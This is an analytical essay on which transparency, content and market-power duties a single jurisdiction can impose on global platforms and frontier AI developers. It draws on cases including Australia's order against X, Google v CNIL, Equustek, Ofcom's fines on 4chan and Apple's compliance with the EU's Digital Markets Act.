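# Which Transparency Duties for Platforms and Frontier AI One Jurisdiction Can Impose Alone

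## Three kinds of duty, and what it takes to impose one alone

An online platform, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or WeChat, stores what its users post and passes it on to the public. The largest platforms run as more or less single worldwide services, but they are subject to the laws of every country where they have users. For a long time this mattered little, because the liberal democracies mostly left platforms alone. But by mid-2021, more than a hundred public inquiries into platforms were under way, according to an estimate cited in *Mapping International Enquiries into the Power of Digital Platforms* (Flew and Su, 2022). The European Union, among others, has since turned its proposals into statutes.

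Lawmakers have applied some of the same methods to artificial intelligence, especially to frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose models. Several laws define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Such a law may require the developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests its models for danger and how it will respond to the results. It may also require the developer to report serious incidents to an authority within a set time.

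A duty on a company that operates worldwide is unilateral if one jurisdiction imposes and enforces it without agreement from any other. A jurisdiction here is any body that makes law for a territory, such as a country, the EU or a US state. A unilateral duty may change very little even if every company obeys it, because the harm can come from places where the duty does not apply.

### Sorting the duties

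A *content duty* requires a platform to remove, block, keep or limit particular material. India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries, for example, require large platforms to try to use technology that finds depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as Trachtman explains in *Platform Responsibility*. Brazil imposed a duty to keep material up in September 2021, when President Jair Bolsonaro temporarily barred social media companies from removing most kinds of post without a court order.

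A *dominance duty* applies to a firm because of its market power, and usually limits how the firm can use that power. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, forbids "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies, from favouring their own products in search results.

A *transparency duty* requires a company to disclose information to the public, to a regulator or to approved researchers. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose how they decide what to remove. The two narrower kinds that matter most for AI are the *publication duty*, which requires a company to make a document public, and the *incident-reporting duty*, which requires it to tell an authority about a harmful or dangerous event before a deadline.

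Scholars sort platform rules in other ways, none of them standard. Flew and Su scanned 65 public inquiries from 2017 to 2020 and chose 20 for close reading. Ten of the 20 dealt mainly with content, seven with competition, and three with digital rights, which cover privacy and the ownership and security of data. Graef and Bostoen, in *A typology of platform power and its regulation*, start from the kind of power a platform holds: over markets, individuals or society. *Policy Approaches to Defining and Enforcing Responsibilities for Online Platforms* comes closest to the sorting used here. It separates responsibilities for unwanted content, those of especially influential platforms, and those to be open about decisions.

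To work out which transparency duties one government can impose alone, it is more useful to sort them by what the company has to do than by the concern they address. Both the cost of complying and the chance that compliance affects what the company does in other countries depend on what it has to do. Flew and Su's scheme sorts by concern, which makes sense for surveying what worries governments, but it has no separate category for disclosure. It puts transparency about algorithms under content, transparency about political advertising under rights, and a proposal that large platforms give advance notice of mergers under competition.

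Some laws fit more than one of these kinds. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights and elections. The platform must write down the assessment and later publish a version of it, which looks like a transparency duty, but the Act also requires it to take effective measures against the risks it finds, and the European Commission supervises the result. A platform that reports a high risk to elections will probably show its users fewer posts of certain kinds, whether or not they are illegal. Trachtman calls this a "gray area", in which a regulator may use a platform to exercise a power over speech that it could not exercise directly.

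It seems best to split the obligation into a transparency duty to assess and publish, and a loosely worded content duty to mitigate. Neither is a dominance duty, because a platform can have 45 million users and still face strong competitors.

Japan's Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, passed in 2020, combines features of a different pair of duties. The government designates large online shopping malls, app stores and advertising platforms by the size of their business in Japan. A designated company must disclose its terms to the merchants who depend on it, including the main factors behind its search rankings. It must also warn them before it changes the terms, and send the economy ministry a yearly report. Market strength triggers the duty, but the company only has to disclose information, so this is a transparency duty under the rule that the required act decides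 the label. By contrast, Japan's smartphone law of 2024 obliges Apple and Google to let rival app stores onto their phones, which is a far larger demand on the same sort of company.

### Prescribing and enforcing

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to a person or an event. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience or punish refusal, for example by seizing money, closing an office, arresting someone, or ordering a network to block a site.

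States have broad grounds for prescribing rules. A state may legislate for what happens on its territory and for its own nationals and companies, and many states also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Their power to enforce those rules is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. So a French fine on a company with no money, staff or customers in France may be valid under French law, but France may have no way to collect it.

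Platforms make it harder to decide which state may prescribe the rules. Trachtman points out that privacy, tax, defamation, intellectual property and consumer law each have their own rule about whose law applies, and that these rules vary by state. He doubts that any single rule could replace them. If the place of incorporation decided which law applied, companies would incorporate wherever suited them, and the states whose citizens bore the effects would lose their say. If the user's location decided it, one transaction could fall under the law of a dozen states.

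Lawyers argued about this in the early years of the commercial internet. David Post, in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, maintained that legal tools made for ordinary cross-border dealings could not settle whose law governs dealings online. Goldsmith (2000), in *Unilateral Regulation of the Internet*, thought the threat of many nations regulating the same transaction was "significantly exaggerated". Goldsmith's view better describes what states went on to do. Governments now routinely legislate for foreign platforms, and the hard disputes are mostly about how far an order may extend and who can enforce it.

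### Four tests

A law has **reach** if it validly applies to the conduct of a company headquartered elsewhere. This depends on jurisdiction to prescribe, the wording of the statute, and any higher law, such as a constitution, that limits the lawmaker.

A law can affect a company it does not legally cover. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, separates legal applicability from three other kinds of exposure. A European client may write the Act's demands into a contract, a company may have to meet those demands in practice to do business in Europe, or investors and regulators may grow uneasy about how the company uses AI even while it remains unclear whether the Act applies. A contract clause does not by itself bring a supplier under the statute, though the supplier may face much the same paperwork. Arguments about the worldwide power of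 EU law sometimes count all of this exposure as legal reach, but most of it is better treated as leverage.

**Leverage** is what a jurisdiction can do to a company that refuses. It has two sources.

One way a state can enforce a duty alone is by controlling access to its market. It can fine the company's local business, order internet providers to block the service, or forbid customers to buy it. The market's value to the company limits this power, since a company that would lose more by obeying than by leaving can leave.

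The other is presence. If the company has its headquarters, engineers, data centres or bank accounts in the jurisdiction, the courts there can reach them whether or not the company sells anything locally. The company can't escape by giving up its local customers; it would have to move. A jurisdiction with a modest number of customers can therefore have a stronger hold on a particular firm than a country with many more.

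States where a company is not headquartered sometimes try to make it establish a local presence. India's 2021 rules require platforms with more than five million Indian users to appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and answers personally to its courts. Trachtman suggests that laws requiring companies to store data locally may have a similar purpose. Companies also have leverage. Flew and Su recall that Facebook removed Australian news sites from its users' feeds in February 2021 to pressure the government into dropping a law on payments to publishers.

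**Spillover** is the effect that complying with one jurisdiction's duty has on people and laws elsewhere. A duty passes the spillover test if the company can perform it for one territory only, or if performing it worldwide would not break any other state's law.

The clearest failure occurs when a "must carry" rule in one state requires a platform to host a post that a "take down" rule in another requires it to remove. Trachtman sees two solutions. Either one state defers to the other, or the platform hides the post only from users in the state that prohibits it. Platforms do this by geo-blocking, which uses a device's internet address to estimate the visitor's location. A French court relied on the same idea in 2000, when it ordered Yahoo! to prevent users in France from accessing Nazi material on its site. Goldsmith defended the ruling, arguing that no border control is perfect and that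 filtering need not be perfect to achieve the regulator's aim.

Trachtman is less sure. Users can get round a geo-block with a virtual private network, which makes a device appear to be in another country. Some courts also refuse to accept geo-blocking. In 2019 the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove defamatory material worldwide if someone had uploaded it from India, and allowed geo-blocking only for uploads from abroad. That year the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts in the EU could order worldwide removal where their own rules on international disputes permitted it. A worldwide order rules out local performance, and it passes the spillover test only if removal breaks no law elsewhere.

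That condition rules out only duties that would make a company break another country's law. If India forbids a post that Canada permits, a duty to remove it worldwide meets the condition, because removal breaks no Canadian law, even though Canadians lose a post they had every right to read. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), finding no true conflict between American and British law where a company could obey both, even though Britain allowed what America prohibited.

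A stricter test would require each state to weigh all such spillovers. *Internet Regulation* (2000) argues that this would demand "a breathtaking degree of cooperation", because one nation's preferences can limit another nation's citizens through many mechanisms, including the way companies build their technology. Goldsmith regarded spillovers as a more serious problem than overlapping laws, but he did not think they made a unilateral rule illegitimate. He saw them as a reason to harmonise laws, though he thought the prospects of doing so were poor in many fields.

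A duty meets the test of **sufficiency** if obeying it achieves its purpose without matching action abroad. A rule against tracking people in the EU can meet this test, but a rule meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model cannot if developers elsewhere carry on. Cooperation may help a duty work without being a condition of imposing it. Mark MacCarthy's *Transparency Recommendations for Regulatory Regimes of Digital Platforms* suggests this kind of cooperation among regulators, through the G7 and G20.

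### What a company does with the order

A company facing a new duty from one jurisdiction has four options. It can comply everywhere, at a cost *W*. It can comply only in that jurisdiction, at a cost *L* that includes maintaining two versions of its product. It can withdraw and lose its local profit, *X*. Or it can defy the law, at an expected cost *D*, which is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. A company that minimises cost will comply if the smaller of *W* and *L* is below both *X* and *D*.

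All the figures in this table are invented. They are yearly costs in millions of euros for an imaginary company that earns 400 in the jurisdiction.

| Option | Order to take down one video | Rule opening the phone to rival app stores | Duty to publish a safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere (*W*) | 30 | 900 | 8 |
| Comply locally, split product (*L*) | 0.1 | 130 | 8.5 |
| Withdraw (*X*) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
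| Defy (*D*) | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.6 × 500 = 300 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |

*The takedown order.* Deleting a video takes almost no engineering work. The cost of 30 for worldwide removal represents angry users and the further orders other governments would send once they saw this one succeed. Geo-blocking costs 0.1, so the company geo-blocks. If the court insists on worldwide removal, geo-blocking no longer satisfies the order. The company would rather face an expected penalty of 10 than a cost of 30, so it refuses. At even odds of enforcement, the court would need a fine above 60 to make the company comply. The fine needed grows with the order's effects abroad. If a second state would fine the company 50 for removing the video, *W* rises to 80 and the first court's fine has to exceed 160.

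The app-store rule costs the company commissions. It would lose 900 if it applied the rule worldwide. If it applies the rule only locally, it loses 90 and spends 40 on building and maintaining a separate version, for a total of 130, the lowest in the column. The company therefore splits its product, much as Apple has done with features that exist only in the EU.

The same rule does not bring a rival app store to a market one tenth the size. Complying there costs the company 49, because lost commissions fall to 9 but the engineering still costs 40. Withdrawing costs only 40. If fines shrink with the market, the expected penalty is 30 and the company defies the law. If the law sets the fine as a share of worldwide revenue and the state can collect it, the fine stays large and the company leaves.

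*The safety report.* Writing the report costs 3, and the company puts the risk of helping competitors and future plaintiffs at 5. Hiding the page from foreign visitors would add 0.5 and achieve nothing, because anyone who can read the report in one country can copy it. The company therefore publishes it worldwide at a total cost of 8. This result assumes that the report contains nothing very sensitive. If the law demanded details whose release would cost 60 in lost advantage, defying the law would be cheaper, at 20. Companies do sometimes breach transparency duties, as the EU's fine on X shows.

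Real decisions involve more factors than this example. A penalty can recur every year, and a company may fight a cheap order because it fears the precedent, or comply with an expensive one to keep a government friendly. Still, the example shows that the size of a fine means little unless we know what compliance costs and whether the company can comply in one jurisdiction only.

### The Brussels effect

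A local law changes a product worldwide when complying everywhere is the cheapest option. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, because the EU supplied the best examples. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. It distinguishes a *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules in places that do not require it, from a *de jure* one, in which other jurisdictions adopt rules influenced by EU law.

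Their account of the de facto form has a company make two decisions: whether to stay in the EU market, and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere as well. Those are the first three rows of the table above, with no row for open defiance. Five factors push towards worldwide compliance:

- a large market, with a few multinational firms serving it;
- rules stricter than those elsewhere on at least some points;
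- a regulator able to write workable rules and punish breaches;
- demand that does not fall away when the rules raise prices or lower quality;
- a high cost of maintaining separate versions.

The de jure form can arise in several ways. A government may copy an EU law because it expects the law to be good. Multinationals that already comply may lobby at home for the same rules, so that local rivals bear the same cost. The EU may also promote its rules in international bodies, or use trade conditions and economic pressure to get other countries to adopt them.

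Siegmann and Anderljung thought both forms likely for parts of the AI Act. They guessed that much of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act would not spread beyond the EU, since offering a separate EU version might cost companies little and the forbidden conduct might be profitable. But they thought disclosure under the Digital Services Act might spread, as long as it did not expose anything too damaging. They noted that if Google had to publish its whole search model, website owners could use it to game the rankings, and Google might then have to keep a separate algorithm for Europe.

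Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, expected a more limited effect that would depend on how companies build their systems. LinkedIn draws on one connected worldwide network, so a rule about its job recommendations would tend to change the whole platform. But a developer that builds separate hiring models for separate clients could follow the EU's rules for European models and skip the expensive parts elsewhere, because software is easier to vary than physical production. Engler made an exception for simple disclosures. He expected companies to tell all website visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, because the notice is trivial to add.

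The two analyses differ on that last point. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed that such a notice would be cheap to extend worldwide, but they expected only a weak effect because it would also be cheap to confine to Europe. We therefore can't predict from low cost alone whether a company will extend the notice or confine it.

Later measurements of cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, favour the cautious reading. Engler had cited these banners as a model case of the de facto effect. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared visits to 525 popular sites from different countries. Only 28% showed a banner in every country, while others showed one mainly in the EU or nowhere. When visited from Germany and Spain, the sites made on average 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than when visited from countries outside the EU. The study's term for such local protection is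 a "Brussels shield".

A cookie banner is an imperfect stand-in for a safety report. Visitors who see a banner may refuse tracking, which costs the site advertising money, so the site has a much stronger reason to confine the banner to Europe than a company has to confine a published document. Even so, the EU's privacy rules reduced tracking of its own residents without changing the web for everyone else, which shows that one jurisdiction can impose a duty alone and achieve its purpose at home without a Brussels effect. Worldwide diffusion becomes important when the duty's purpose lies partly abroad.

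Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thought it was too early to measure the AI Act's influence and doubted that the Act would repeat the success of the EU's data protection law. Many of the Act's provisions are procedural and open-ended, and he expected regulators around the world, including those in the EU, to borrow selectively from one another.

### The argument for transparency duties

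Of the three kinds of duty, transparency duties look like the easiest for one jurisdiction to impose alone. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A state may demand information about a service that a company offers to its people, or from a company on its territory, without telling anyone how to behave elsewhere.
2. Disclosure usually costs less than changing a product or giving up revenue, so a state needs less leverage to obtain it.
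3. A company can send a report to one regulator only, which keeps performance local. If the duty is to publish, the company can publish to the whole world.
4. Publishing to the whole world seldom breaks another state's law.
5. Content and dominance duties more often fail on one of these points. Content duties collide with foreign speech laws when they apply worldwide, and dominance duties cost so much that only a large market can insist on them.
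6. Therefore transparency duties are the easiest to impose alone.

The premise about reach is less secure when the information concerns events abroad. A developer may have trained and tested a model in one country before offering it in another. If the second country demands the records of that training, it is demanding information about foreign conduct. A company may also object on free-speech grounds to a law that tells it what to publish.

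Whether the premise about cost holds depends on what the state wants to know. A company loses little by publishing a summary of its safety policy. But keeping a ranking algorithm or a model's technical details secret may be worth more to the company than the fine, as the Google example and the altered safety report in the table illustrate. Laws can soften this by letting companies black out sensitive passages, though this makes the document less informative.

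The premise about foreign law also has exceptions. Privacy, trade-secret and national-security laws can forbid a disclosure, and some states have blocking statutes, which bar companies from giving certain documents to foreign authorities. These conflicts seem rarer than conflicts over speech, but an incident report could cause one if it contains personal data or details of an unrepaired security flaw.

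The argument may be weakest in its comparison with content duties. In the invented table, the cheapest duty was a takedown that the company could perform by geo-blocking, at a cost of 0.1 compared with 8 for the report. A state that is satisfied with hiding a video from its own residents can quite easily impose that duty alone. The difficulty arises when local removal does not serve the state's purpose because copies remain easy to reach, and the state seeks a worldwide order. So the advantage of transparency duties, if they have one, would be that a state can get the information it wants without needing a broader order. Even then, the information has to be useful to someone who can act on it, which neither cheap disclosure nor a willing company guarantees. Determining how often the premises hold requires looking at what governments have ordered and what companies then did.

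## Content duties: Australia's order that X remove a video worldwide

On 15 April 2024 an attacker repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel as he gave a sermon at a church in Wakeley, New South Wales. An 11-second video of the attack spread on social media. The next day Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, ordered X to take it down. X agreed to hide posts containing the video from users in Australia but left them up for everyone else. The Commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone, and the dispute went to court.

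The order listed the web addresses of 65 posts containing the video. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the Commissioner can send a removal notice about "class 1 material", which includes film so violent that the national classification board would probably refuse to classify it. The platform must then take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, normally within 24 hours. Some other platforms had deleted their copies when the Commissioner approached them.

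On 22 April the Federal Court granted an interim injunction that required X to hide the posts from all users worldwide. X's lawyer had only just received the papers. The court extended the injunction while both sides prepared their arguments, and X continued to block the posts only in Australia.

The Commissioner objected that many people in Australia used a virtual private network (VPN) and could still see the posts despite X's geo-block. Neither side disputed that closing this gap completely would mean hiding the posts worldwide.

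### What the court thought reasonable

On 13 May the court refused to extend the injunction any further. But the judge, Kennett (2024), accepted the Commissioner's argument in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* that X's geo-block had not fully removed the video in the Act's sense. Under the Act, a platform has removed material when none of the "end-users in Australia" can reach it, and Kennett took that phrase to mean everyone physically in the country, including people using VPNs.

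X won because the Act let the regulator require only what was reasonable, and a worldwide removal went beyond that. X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts, since other platforms had done so and it would have broken no American law. But what the regulator could reasonably require depended on the expense, the technical difficulty, the time allowed and the other interests affected. The parties disagreed only about the other interests. A worldwide order would have let an Australian official decide what X could show to people in every other country, most of whom had no connection with Australia.

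Kennett relied on the comity of nations, the principle that states respect one another's authority over their own affairs. Australian courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate matters that belong to another state unless it says so clearly. The Act expressly extends to conduct abroad, and Kennett agreed that X could breach it through decisions made in the United States. But he did not think this settled how much a removal notice could require.

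He would have refused the injunction even if the Commissioner's case on the statute had been stronger. The video was still available on other sites, so hiding it on X would not stop anyone who wanted to see it. Both sides' experts on US law agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and he wrote that "courts rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced".

This was one judge's decision on an urgent interim application, and he noted that he had had little time to research the Act's history. The Commissioner dropped the case on 5 June 2024, according to the file in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), so his reading of the Act was never tested at a full trial. The decision also depends on the wording of one statute. If Parliament explicitly wrote worldwide removal into the Act, the presumption would no longer help X, though enforcement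 would still be a problem.

### Two European rulings from 2019

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had considered worldwide removal five years earlier, in two cases decided nine days apart.

The first concerned the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the EU ask a search engine to stop showing certain links in searches for their name. In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to apply these removals to every version of its search engine worldwide. The European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) recounts that Google removed the links only from its European versions and used geo-blocking to hide them from anyone searching in France, whichever version they used. CNIL fined Google €100,000.

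The court sided mostly with Google. According to the court's press release, *The operator of a search engine is not required to carry out* (2019), EU law required Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all the member states and to take steps to discourage people in the EU from reaching them through foreign versions, but not to remove them worldwide. The judgment, the CJEU's *Google v CNIL* (2019), accepted that the EU's lawmakers had the power to require worldwide removal, because a link seen abroad can still harm a person in Europe. But they had not used that power, and many countries either don't recognise the right to have such links removed or balance privacy and access to information differently.

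EU law did not forbid worldwide removal either, so a national authority could still order it after weighing the person's privacy against the public's right to information. France's highest administrative court nevertheless annulled CNIL's fine in March 2020, because no French statute extended the right to removal beyond the EU.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, an Austrian Green politician sued over a user's post that called her a "corrupt oaf". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop showing the post, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. Austria's supreme court then asked the CJEU how broad such an order could be, given that the EU's e-commerce directive forbids states from making platforms monitor everything their users post.

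The CJEU held that the directive allows a court to order the removal of identical copies. The order can also cover reworded versions that carry essentially the same message, provided that the platform does not have to judge for itself whether each one is unlawful. The directive set no territorial limit, so a national court could order worldwide removal if the order complied with international law. The CJEU did not explain what international law requires of such orders.

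The two rulings can be reconciled, because both left worldwide orders to national law. In the Google case, the right came from EU law and applied only within the EU, so a regulator needed another source of authority to issue a wider order. In the Facebook case, the claim came from Austrian law, and the only question was whether an EU directive barred it. Neither ruling could require a court outside the EU to enforce a worldwide order.

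### A Canadian order in an American court

The Canadian case *Google v. Equustek* shows what can happen when a company challenges a worldwide order in its home country's courts. Equustek, a small maker of networking equipment in British Columbia, had sued a former distributor, Datalink, for selling a rival product built with Equustek's trade secrets. Datalink ignored the court's orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved the material to new pages.

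In 2014 a court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have done little for Equustek. The majority said Google could ask the provincial court to change the order if obeying it meant breaking another country's law.

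Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States in November 2017. The court relied on a statute that protects online services from liability for material supplied by others. Equustek did not defend the case. Google then used this ruling to ask the British Columbia court to lift its order, but the court refused in 2018. The American ruling meant that Google did not have to remove the sites under US law, not that US law prohibited Google from removing them.

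X was in the same position in Australia, since American law allowed it to delete the posts and no American court could force it to. Yet the Canadian order stood and the Australian one lapsed, partly because the Canadian courts were using a general power to grant injunctions, while Kennett had to interpret a statute. A worldwide order is also much easier to defend if most countries prohibit the same thing. Few countries would object to the removal of a shop selling goods made with stolen trade secrets, but adults in many countries could lawfully watch the video of the stabbing.

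### Hiding a post and deleting it

Applying the four tests to these cases separates local blocks from worldwide removal fairly cleanly.

None of the courts doubted that a state may require a foreign platform to hide material from people in that state. Their doubts about reach concerned hiding it from people elsewhere, and were mostly about whether the lawmaker had clearly claimed the power to require that.

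A regulator also has more leverage to get content blocked in its own country than removed worldwide. X agreed to a geo-block and Google adopted one, as a company would be expected to when blocking costs little and the market is worth keeping. To get the video removed worldwide, the Commissioner would have had to rely on fines and on X's interest in its Australian business, because the courts where X is based would not have helped. Canada had more leverage over Google, which sold advertising there and showed no sign of leaving.

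Spillover is harder to judge. A local block causes very little. Worldwide removal passes the lenient version of the test, because X could have deleted the video without breaking any other country's law. The US First Amendment restrains governments but leaves private companies free to delete what they like. The order would have clashed with American free-speech law only if Australia had asked an American court to force X to comply. Still, Australia would have had difficulty enforcing its order, and worldwide removal would have denied people elsewhere access to lawful material without giving them any say.

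Other governments could claim the same power. Kennett mentioned public alarm that such a power "might be used by a variety of regimes for a variety of purposes". If every state could delete posts for the whole world, a platform would carry only what the strictest of them allowed. Geo-blocking lets Australia apply its own standards of decency without accepting other countries' standards.

The regulators' best reply is about **sufficiency**. CNIL argued against Google, and the Commissioner later argued against X, that people can easily avoid a local block. They are right about the technology, but how much this matters depends on who gets past the block.

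Deleting the video from X would not stop someone who switches on a VPN to watch it, because they could also find it on another website. Worldwide removal would protect only people in Australia who already use a VPN for work or privacy and come across the video in their feed. X could probably protect many of them by hiding the posts from any account whose phone number or past logins place its owner in Australia, which would barely affect users in other countries.

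An imperfect block can still achieve most of what a regulator wants when the harm comes from accidental exposure. *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, published by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, cites a finding by the Children's Commissioner that 59% of children had come across pornography without looking for it. A block that any determined teenager can get round would still prevent many of those encounters.

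The case for worldwide removal is stronger when the harm happens abroad. Even if nobody had a VPN, a block in Canada would not affect Datalink's customers in other countries, and a block in Austria would not protect a politician's reputation in Germany. Removing the stabbing video, however, was meant to protect people in Australia. The fact that some of them could get around a local block does not seem a strong enough reason for Australia to decide what the rest of the world can see.

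### 4chan: a company with no local presence

Google, Facebook and X all had business to lose in the places that gave them orders. The American message board 4chan, by contrast, says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. According to the court opinion excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom treated 4chan as covered by the UK's Online Safety Act because the site claimed more than 20 million monthly visitors, over 7% of them in the UK, and used those figures to attract advertisers.

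In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its written assessment of the risk that users would meet illegal content. It later asked for the company's worldwide revenue as well. 4chan supplied neither, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, with a further £100 a day that eventually came to £6,000. The fines grew in March 2026, as set out in Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025):

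| Failure | Fine | Further daily penalty, from April to 1 June at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| Terms of service that did not explain how users are protected | £20,000 | £100 |

4chan's lawyer answered with an AI-generated cartoon of a hamster (Help Net Security, *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*, 2026).

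None of this required 4chan to change anything for users elsewhere. Ofcom stated in March that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. 4chan could have applied age checks only to British visitors, or blocked those visitors altogether. Ofcom still could not make the company obey, even though the duty had hardly any effect outside Britain.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case, holding that Ofcom is part of a foreign government and that American law generally protects foreign governments from lawsuits. He left other questions undecided, including whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment and whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

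Both sides have since overstated what the ruling gives them. An Ofcom spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*, said the court had acknowledged Ofcom's right to investigate, but Judge Contreras expressly took no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), maintains in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that the judge made it clear Ofcom would fail in an American court. Contreras did remark that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks were not part of the decision, but they suggest that Ofcom would struggle to collect a penalty in the United States.

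Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, came close to accepting this on 20 October 2026, when she told a committee of MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users, and three were still running unchanged. Ofcom had said in March that it had issued 16 fines against six companies, so the two totals probably count different things.

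Unpaid fines are a poor measure of Britain's leverage over American sites in general. Byrne says Ofcom has contacted about 200 American platforms and only four have refused, all of them his clients. He is a campaigner, and platforms that didn't refuse may not have complied, but his count suggests that open defiance is rare, even though many of these companies might have the same defence in an American court. A site that blocks the UK also stops exposing British users, except those with a VPN, to whatever worried Ofcom, although Ofcom (2025) keeps such sites on a watchlist.

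Without relying on American courts, Ofcom can also ask a British court to order internet providers in the UK to block 4chan, or to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving it. Byrne expected that Ofcom might seek a block next. He thinks users would easily get around one with VPNs, but he accepts that the UK has "the sovereign right" to impose it, because the order would bind British companies and not his client.

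So a state can impose a local block alone, even when it has no power over the company. A block is a crude substitute for the age checks Ofcom asked for, because it also keeps adults out.

A duty to hand over information has no such substitute. Ofcom could have the whole of 4chan blocked and still not have the risk assessment it requested in April 2025. It can get information from companies with more at stake in Britain than 4chan. Meta, TikTok and X challenged its demands for detailed figures on their content moderation, and London's High Court ruled against them in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*). X had complained that answering would cost it millions of pounds.

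## Duties on dominant platforms: the EU's Digital Markets Act and Apple

Apple has far more to lose in the EU than 4chan has in Britain. Since 2024 it has let Europeans install apps from rival stores, accepted outside payment systems and repeatedly changed its fees because of the Digital Markets Act. It has limited most of these changes to the EU.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, covers ten kinds of "core platform service", such as search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for such a service if it has either a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU (Mak, 2026, *Transatlantic Perspectives on Digital Platform Governance and Competition Policy*).

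A company can argue against being designated a gatekeeper. Apple did so successfully for Apple Maps, which relatively few Europeans use, and for Apple Ads, which has a very small share of online advertising (The Brussels Times' *Low usage of Apple Ads, Maps spares firm extra EU regulatory scrutiny*). But in July 2026 an EU court rejected its challenge to the designations of iOS and the App Store (iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules*, 2026). By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 designated services: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

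Size stands in for market power here. Under ordinary competition law, a regulator has to prove that a company dominates a market and has abused its position, which can take a very long time. Fletcher (2023), in *International pro-competition regulation of digital platforms*, points out that an EU court upheld the Commission's decision on Google's shopping results more than 12 years after the first complaint. A gatekeeper has six months from designation to comply with a list of rules. Among other things, it must:

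- let users install other app stores and delete apps that came with the phone;
- let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere (the "anti-steering" rule);
- give rival devices and services access to the operating system features that its own products use;
- rank rivals' products by the same standards as its own;
- get users' consent before combining their personal data across its services.

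The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeating a breach within eight years. After three breaches in eight years, it can also order the sale of part of the business. Apple's revenue was about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, so a 10% fine would be about $39 billion.

### An iPhone for Europe

In January 2024 Apple announced that EU users would be able to use other app stores and payment systems. According to *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), an analysis by China's state news agency, Xinhua, developers who accepted the new terms had to pay a "Core Technology Fee" of €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, beyond the first million. An app with 3 million such installations and €2 million in sales would have owed Apple €1 million, even if customers had got it from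 a rival store.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, roughly 0.15% of its yearly revenue, for breaking the anti-steering rule. Apple appealed, but it also relaxed its restrictions on links to outside offers while adding two more kinds of fee. According to Xinhua, each time the EU made Apple open its system, Apple found a new way to keep some control.

In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced its latest terms for the EU, a single set that applies from 1 October. Under these terms, Apple drops the installation fee and takes a percentage of digital sales, which depends on where customers get the app and how they pay.

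| Route to the customer | Apple's standard share of €100 | Reduced share |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, Apple's payment system | €26 | €15 |
| App Store, another payment system in the app | €20 | €10 |
| App Store, link to an outside website | €15 | €10 |
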